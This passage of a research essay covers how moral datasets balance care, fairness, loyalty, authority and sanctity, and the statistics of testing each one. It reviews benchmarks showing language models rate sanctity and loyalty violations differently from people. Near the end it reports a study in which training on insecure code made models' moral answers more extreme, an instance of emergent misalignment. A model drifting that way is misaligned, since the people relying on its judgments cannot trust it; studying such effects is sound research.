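One standard is how important people consider each foundation in surveys. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports the scores of 1,282 Norwegians on a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that scores each foundation from 6 to 36. The averages were 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for sanctity.

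It makes sense to subtract 6 from each of these scores before turning them into shares, because a person who gives a foundation no weight still scores 6 on it. Care and fairness then get 24% each, loyalty and authority 18% each, and sanctity 16%. The scores of politically moderate Americans give almost the same shares, with 15% for sanctity.

A dataset builder who adopts this standard still has to decide whose weights to use, because the shares would vary from one public to another. Applying the same method to the 19-nation survey, and averaging its two kinds of fairness, gives sanctity 20% in Egypt but 13% in Ireland. Within the United States, conservatives would choose a more even split than liberals, as *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* would predict.

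A bigger problem is that how highly people rate a foundation doesn't determine how many cases it should have. People can rate all the foundations highly. A believer might consider desecration one of the worst things a person can do and still think a few examples are enough to teach it.

### Equal shares

An equal split avoids having to choose a public, but it depends on the list of categories. With the five original foundations, each gets 20%, so the binding foundations get 60% in total. Adding liberty reduces that to 50%, and using the eight categories in Hofmann and colleagues' study reduces it to 37.5%. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality, as the 2023 questionnaire does, gives fairness twice the share of any other foundation. Moral foundations theorists have always expected their list to change, so its current length seems a poor basis for deciding how much of a model's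 training data should concern sanctity.

| Standard | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in daily life (United States and Canada) | 63% | 17% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Weight given by the public (Norway) | 24% | 24% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Equal shares can still leave each foundation with very few scenarios. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes 25 scenarios based on moral foundations theory, five for each foundation, so a single changed answer moves a foundation's score by 20 percentage points. The paper presents its scenarios as a probe of how models reason, not as a benchmark, so this is less of a flaw than it would be in a test of moral knowledge.

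### Enough cases to test each foundation

For testing, what matters is the number of cases, whatever share of the dataset they make up. Suppose a model gives the expected answer on a fraction *p* of *n* sanctity cases, drawn at random from all the cases one would like to know about. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, so planners normally assume that value. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* must be at least 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², which is 384.2, so 385 cases are needed. The formula doesn't include how common the foundation is in daily life or in the rest of the dataset, so sanctity needs as many cases as care.

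Even a large dataset can have too few sanctity cases to measure a model's accuracy on them precisely. DailyDilemmas (Chiu et al.) reports that sanctity is notably low among its 1,360 dilemmas, but not exactly how low. If the figure were 2%, there would be about 27 sanctity cases, and a model that got half of them right could have a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%, a margin of 19 points either way. With sanctity at 2%, it would take 19,250 dilemmas to collect 385 sanctity cases. Writing 385 cases specifically for each of the five foundations would take 1,925.

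| Cases | Margin in percentage points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Each foundation in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* |
| 17 | 24 | A typical foundation in the Moral Foundations Vignettes |
| 27 | 19 | 2% of DailyDilemmas |
| 44 | 15 | Sanctity in the set by Jung and colleagues |
| 385 | 5 | The target |

Comparing two foundations takes more cases than measuring one. If a model is right on half of 385 care cases and half of 385 sanctity cases, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 769 cases of each. Showing that a model handles sanctity slightly worse than care requires the larger number.

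The formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, also understates the uncertainty in small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated data. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every answer right, because the margin is then zero. One alternative the paper recommends, the Wilson interval, runs from about 88% to 100% for 27 correct answers out of 27.

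Bowyer and colleagues add that a benchmark's large total size doesn't make the results on its subtasks more precise, so each subtask needs its own margin of error. Related questions are also a problem because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. This matters for moral datasets that contain several versions of one story.

### Datasets that cover every foundation

Some dataset builders have deliberately written or collected cases for every foundation. *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the 30 scored questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the 132 Moral Foundations Vignettes. A model agrees or disagrees with single statements, then picks the more moral of two. Coverage is good, but each foundation has only six questions and mostly 16 or 17 vignettes, far fewer than 385.

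*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the set for models that can read images. It used GPT-4o to write ten versions of each of the 116 vignettes that describe moral violations, with new characters and places but the same central event. It turned each of the resulting 1,160 scenarios into a picture with a speech bubble and built three tasks: judging whether the behaviour is wrong, naming the foundation it violates, and choosing what the character should say. The benchmark contains 4,640 image-instruction pairs.

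Writing ten versions of each of the 17 sanctity vignettes gives 170 scenarios, but they provide less information than 170 separate ones. If answers to the *m* versions of a story correlate at *r*, a standard correction divides the number of scenarios by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 170 scenarios count as about 31, and the margin of error is 18 percentage points instead of 7.5. If a model always treats all ten versions alike, the 170 scenarios count as only 17. The rewrites show whether a model's answer changes with the setting, but they add little about kinds of sanctity that the original vignettes left out.

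*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design, with 1,079 dilemmas that each offer six courses of action, one for each original foundation and one for liberty. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas and graded more than 2,500 drafts against a list of rules, and the researchers kept those with the best grades and balance. By their count, care appears in 1,068 of the dilemmas, authority in 1,003, fairness in 947, loyalty in 821, liberty in 806 and sanctity in 803.

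The 803 sanctity cases are more than enough in number, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, but it is less certain that they really test sanctity. In the sample dilemma, a manager at a software company discovers a security flaw that could expose users' data. The caring option is to warn the users at once, and the loyal one is to fix the problem quietly with the team. The sanctity option is to halt every other project and concentrate on "cleansing the software". A model may reject this option simply because it is bad management. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that sanctity was harder to represent than care or fairness, and suggest adding cultural contexts.

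### Realistic and contrived cases

The vignettes have the opposite problem, because their sanctity cases can be vivid but far-fetched. Ji and colleagues say that the vignettes describe plausible everyday situations, and many do. In the samples in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the fairness case is a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and the authority case is a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders. But the sanctity case is much like the 1993 story about the man and the chicken.

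If a model responds differently to the chicken than to the exam, the reason could be the foundation or the strangeness of the story. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* argues more broadly that psychologists' focus on extreme cases such as murder and incest risks neglecting the ordinary ones people face. Care cases can be strange too. Haidt has asked people about sticking a pin into the palm of a child they don't know. But dataset builders have plenty of ordinary care cases to choose from, so a few strange ones matter less.

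Ordinary sanctity cases exist. The 5.2% that Hofmann and colleagues recorded amounts to about 200 events, all described by people who had just experienced or heard about them. The friend who won't shower, from the set by Jung and colleagues, is another realistic case. Builders could find cases about sacred matters by repeating the smartphone study in devout communities. Participants might write about a guest who brought the wrong food to a house in mourning, or a colleague who scheduled lunch during a fast. The study would also measure how often these matters come up in those communities.

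### Which standard suits which purpose

A dataset meant to describe people's moral lives should give each foundation a share that matches how often it comes up in the population being described. If the aim is to describe what people value, shares based on surveys are better. Neither aim requires equal shares, which would misrepresent a population that rarely thinks about sanctity as badly as one that thinks about it constantly.

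The best test design is to collect enough cases of every foundation, report each score separately, and combine them with weights only if someone needs a single figure. Suppose a model gets 95% of care cases right, 90% of fairness cases, 85% each of loyalty and authority cases, and 60% of sanctity cases (invented figures). Its overall score is 91% with the daily-life weights, 85% with the Norwegian ones and 83% with equal ones. A test with 385 cases per foundation can produce all three. A test whose cases match daily-life proportions can't do this well unless it is very large, because its sanctity score is too imprecise to reweight. The 91% overall score also doesn't show the model's weakness on sanctity, which the test was supposed to find.

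Shares are harder to set for training data, because the mix of examples may affect both what a model can recognize and how readily it raises a concern. With only a handful of sanctity cases, a model may miss the sanctity concern in a question about mourning food, but if a fifth of its examples are about sanctity, it may start to treat a question about cleaning the fridge as one about defilement. The figure of 385 doesn't apply here because it is based on how precisely a test measures a model, not on how many examples the model needs to learn from.

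A reasonable starting point would be a minimum number of varied, realistic cases for each foundation, with the rest of the dataset reflecting the questions users are likely to ask. Builders could train copies of a model on different mixes and test them all on the same questions, including ordinary ones where sanctity is irrelevant. The right minimum for sanctity would be the point at which adding more sanctity cases stops improving the model's answers about sanctity or starts to worsen its answers to the ordinary questions.

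## Whether the imbalance appears in language models

Most recent language models judge disloyalty more leniently than people do, and they usually score lower on test items about sanctity than on items about care or fairness. No study has traced either pattern to moral datasets. Developers also train models on web text, human preferences and safety rules, any of which could produce the same patterns.

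### Early models

Early general-purpose models gave rather different results. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. They added up the gaps between each model's five scores and the average scores of liberals, moderates and conservatives in several human samples.

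Most of the models were closest to conservatives. DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, differed from conservatives in an online sample by a total of 1.23 points across the five foundations, and from liberals in the same sample by 4.03. PaLM was closest to South Korean conservatives (0.90) and almost as close to South Korean moderates (0.93).

DaVinci2 still gave the most weight to care and fairness, not loyalty or sanctity, but its scores were fairly even, as conservatives' scores are. A model that gave the same middling answer to every question would probably look conservative by this measure too.

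Prompts could change the result. When told that it was liberal, DaVinci2 reproduced the liberal emphasis on care and fairness. When told that it was conservative, it reduced its emphasis on fairness so much that it resembled real conservatives less than it had with no instruction. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines a model's default answers separately from its answers when it plays a liberal, a conservative or a person with a given background. A model that leans liberal by default may or may not represent conservatives accurately when asked to.

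### How severely models judge each kind of wrong

Peter Kirgis's *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compares how 21 models from six companies and a human sample rated 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than the human sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Even so, the models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did.

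Larger and more capable models from almost every company were further from the human average. They rated loyalty and authority lower, and care, fairness and liberty higher. Kirgis describes the human sample as nationally representative, but Blumenau and Lauderdale report that it included nobody over 40. The gap might well be different with a sample that included older people.

Kirgis charts the gaps without listing their sizes, but two other papers allow a rough estimate. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) had six models rate 90 of the vignettes five times each. Yan and colleagues reproduce the human averages for the full set of vignettes: 2.79 for care, 2.80 for fairness, 1.99 for loyalty, 2.34 for authority and 2.81 for sanctity.

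The models' average for loyalty was 1.50, about half a point below the human figure, while their average for fairness, 2.86, was almost the same as the human one. The results for sanctity were mixed, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 2.36 and DeepSeek V-3 at 2.92. GPT-4 and Gemini rated care violations less severe than the human average, at 2.52 and 2.31, which doesn't fit the pattern Kirgis found.

Oliver and colleagues also compared the individualizing foundations with the binding ones. People rate violations of the individualizing foundations as more serious too, by about 0.4 points if each foundation counts equally.

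| Raters | Individualizing average minus binding average |
|---|---|
| People | about 0.4 |
| Grok 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| Mistral | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V-3 | 0.84 |
| Claude | 0.93 |

Between 45% and 78% of each model's gap also appears in people's ratings, partly because the loyalty vignettes describe fairly mild acts, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The comparison is approximate because the human figures cover more vignettes. Each model's gap also has a standard error of 0.17, so Grok 3 may not differ from people.

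### Models from 2026

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 229 good and bad acts, each labelled with one foundation. Each time, a model chose the morally better of two people, each described by one act. Zhang and colleagues turned about 1,700 such choices per model into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

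Authority acts had the highest average rating in eight models and loyalty acts in the other two. Sanctity acts had the lowest in all ten. Averaged over the models, authority had 1,019 points and sanctity 972. In the Elo system, the chance that an item rated *A* beats one rated *B* is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

For 1,019 against 972, this is about 57%, so the difference is modest.

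The ratings measure how good a person seems, so a model that strongly condemned sanctity violations would give sanctity a low average. The average also depends on how many of a foundation's acts are admirable and how many are terrible. The ratings therefore don't show that these models value authority most and sanctity least.

Zhang and colleagues recalculated the ranking with only 20 acts, four per foundation, covering the same range from extreme wrong to extreme virtue. Care, which had an average rank of 3.7 with all the acts, then came first in every model. Authority fell from 1.3 to 4.6, and sanctity rose from last to about third. Even this smaller set is a doubtful test of sanctity, because two of its sanctity acts, dumping toxic waste into a neighbourhood's water and volunteering to treat contagious patients, could as easily count as care.

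### Benchmark scores by foundation

Two benchmarks report separate scores for each foundation, but they measure different things. The first, *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025), compares a model's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with average human answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score for a foundation is

score = 100 × (1 − average distance from the human answer / 5).

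| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Drop from care to sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95.2 | 93.7 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.1 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.5 | 91.4 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 15.0 |
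| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.7 | 84.2 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 18.2 |

GPT-4o's score of 82.5 for sanctity means its answers differed from the human answers by an average of 0.875 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale. The score doesn't show the direction of the difference, so GPT-4o could have given sanctity more weight than people do.

The human baseline also falls, from 95.2 for care to 86.1 for sanctity. Jiao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, but it presumably reflects how far individuals are from the average, since the average would score 100. People disagree more about sanctity than about care, so any one set of answers is likely to be further from the average. The baseline falls 9.1 points and GPT-4o's score falls 11.7, so 2.6 points of the drop are particular to GPT-4o. Llama's score falls 9.1 points more than the baseline.

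The second benchmark is MM-MoralBench, the picture-based test by Yan and colleagues, which scores answers as right or wrong. The table gives accuracy averaged over its three tasks. Guessing would score 38.1%.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3% | 79.5% | 59.7% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 85.1% | 69.0% | 65.6% | 61.5% |
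| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 89.8% | 66.6% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.7% | 90.8% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 63.6% |

All four models were least accurate on sanctity, although people had rated the original sanctity vignettes as the most serious. The models often classified violations of the binding foundations as violations of care or fairness, or as not moral violations at all.

The gap between fairness and sanctity was smaller in the newer models. It shrank from 31 points in GPT-4o to 27 in GPT-5, and from 29 to 24 between the two Gemini models. Kirgis, by contrast, found that more capable models' severity ratings were further from people's. Both trends can be real, since a model may get better at recognizing a concern while giving it less weight.

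### Accuracy, endorsement and mention

Low accuracy on sanctity, low endorsement of it and rare mention of it are three different findings. Take the man who lines a rabbit hutch with pages from a holy book:

- A model has low accuracy if it can't tell that the act raises a question of sanctity, and calls it unfair instead.
- It has low endorsement if it recognizes the desecration but rates the act as only slightly wrong.
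- It rarely mentions sanctity if the man asks whether old books make good bedding for rabbits and the answer covers only ink and absorbency.

A model can have low accuracy, low endorsement or rare mention without the other two. An atheist scholar of religion, for example, would have high accuracy and low endorsement on sanctity, and might mention it constantly. More varied sanctity cases might improve a model's accuracy, but whether to raise its endorsement is a moral question. Rare mention may not need a remedy, since sanctity also came up rarely in the daily lives Hofmann and colleagues recorded.

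MM-MoralBench's accuracy scores partly measure whether a model endorses the benchmark's moral judgments. The answer key labels every original violation as wrong, but on average 11.2% of people did not judge the sanctity vignettes wrong. A model that gives the minority's answer scores lower even if it can correctly identify the moral concern. Even the task of naming the foundation partly measures endorsement, because one option is that the act is not morally wrong.

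The study by Oliver and colleagues offers some evidence about which moral foundations models mention. Each model justified every rating in one sentence, and a classifier then labelled the justification with a foundation. The label matched the intended foundation for about 82% of care and fairness vignettes, 46% of loyalty vignettes and 32% of sanctity vignettes. Models may therefore condemn an impure act by describing it as harmful or disrespectful. However, the paper also reports 93% for sanctity and doesn't clearly explain the difference, so the 32% needs checking.

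Even a reliable figure would cover only justifications of acts that the researchers chose because they were impure. To measure properly how often models mention sanctity, researchers would have to give them ordinary requests, such as for recipes or funeral plans, and count how often the models bring it up when it is relevant and when it isn't.

### Whether questionnaires predict what models do

The moral views a model endorses on a questionnaire may also have little to do with how it behaves. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. For moral foundations, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice upheld the foundation in question, for instance by telling the user not to defy a boss.

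The models' questionnaire scores predicted their behaviour poorly, with negative or only weakly positive correlations between the two across all three questionnaires. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote reference letters that praised a woman for her "warm and generous spirit". Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire statements may trigger safety training that subtler tasks don't.

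Many models also changed their answers when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in both orders for only 19% of the statements about sexism. Rewording the statements made much less difference.

The study can't rule out a moderate link between scores and behaviour, because it compared only 16 models on the advice task after excluding one that couldn't follow the instructions. With 16 models, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.6. But the study also provides no evidence that a questionnaire can predict a model's advice, which anyone who wants to use one for that purpose needs.

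Abdulhai and colleagues seemed to find such a link in a test of charitable giving. They chose prompts that raised DaVinci2's score on one foundation, then asked the model to donate to Save the Children. It gave an average of $93 with no prompt, $145 with a loyalty prompt about sacrificing oneself for one's country, and $88 with a care prompt about not liking to cause harm. The prompts changed both the scores and the donations, but the care prompt didn't increase giving to a children's charity. The experiment also doesn't show that a model's default scores predict its default behaviour.

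The early finding that models resembled conservatives therefore describes their questionnaire answers. The same caution applies to the LLM Ethics Benchmark scores. Vignette ratings may be more informative because they concern concrete acts, but Jung and colleagues point out that they still use a fixed answer scale and don't resemble how people use models. A model that rates disloyalty leniently might still advise users to stand by their friends.

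### Possible causes

General web text is the most obvious source of a model's moral outlook. Oliver and colleagues note that it over-represents secular, Western writing. But web text also contains plenty about sanctity. Yu and colleagues found patterns of activity inside models that they matched to sanctity. Web texts that triggered these patterns included an advertisement for teaching children the Bible and a complaint that chemicals poison our air, water and food.

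Preference training is a second possible explanation. In this later stage of training, people or other models rate answers, and the model learns to produce the kind that scores well. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that it shifted DaVinci3, a later GPT-3 model that was closest to South Korean moderates instead of conservatives. Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to have similar profiles. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because companies also choose their own web text and safety rules.

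Kirgis suggests that the low loyalty ratings may be a side effect of training models to be honest, because many loyalty dilemmas set loyalty against honesty. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year, for example, is disloyal but may be telling the truth. If Kirgis is right, adding loyalty cases to a moral dataset would have little effect unless the cases covered that conflict.

Preference training may also change a model's questionnaire answers more than it changes other measures of its values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models before and after training to follow instructions. Questionnaire scores for helpful, socially minded values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but a measure based on the probabilities that models assign to text did not show the same change.

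Safety rules are a third possible explanation. Yan and colleagues note that technical reports from OpenAI and Google emphasize preventing harm, which is close to care, and reducing bias, which is close to fairness. They also suggest that sanctity scores are lower because the scenarios often involve religion or sex, where models tend to choose evasive answers. These are plausible guesses, but the benchmark wasn't designed to test them.

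Moral datasets are the fourth possible source of the imbalance, and the evidence for them is the weakest. None of these studies establishes that the companies trained their models on Social-Chem-101, ETHICS or similar collections. Such datasets are also tiny compared with the trillions of words that large models learn from. The rules in Social-Chem-101 total about three million words.

But a small amount of later training can have a large effect. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on code with security flaws and separate copies on secure code. The models then answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19% originally.

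Repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent in all four models. Code is not a moral dataset, so changes in a model's questionnaire answers don't have to come from examples about the moral foundations.

### An experiment on the mix of foundations

Researchers could test the role of moral datasets directly by changing the proportions of the foundations in the training data and measuring the effect on the model. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the causal link is untested. Kirgis suggests training open models further as a next step, which would make the experiment affordable for researchers outside the large companies.

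Costa and Vicente's results show why careful controls would be necessary. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers from 19% to 48%. The version trained on insecure code had a share 54 percentage points higher than the original model's, but only 25 points higher than that of the version trained on secure code. The other 29 points may come from further training of any kind.

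An experiment on moral datasets could use four copies of one model:

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 10,000 rules in the proportions of an existing dataset |
| 3 | 10,000 rules with equal shares for the five foundations |
| 4 | 10,000 sentences of similar length with no moral content |

Comparing the second and third copies would isolate the effect of the proportions, provided the two sets of rules matched in number, length and strictness. Harsher loyalty rules, for example, could raise the loyalty ratings regardless of how many there were. If the third copy recognized sanctity more often, rated disloyalty more severely or brought up relevant customs more readily, the mix of foundations would matter for that result. If the two copies behaved alike, more balanced data would probably not be enough to change the model.

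Researchers would also need to repeat the tests after preference training. Commercial models usually go through it before release, and it could erase whatever the model had learned from the moral dataset.
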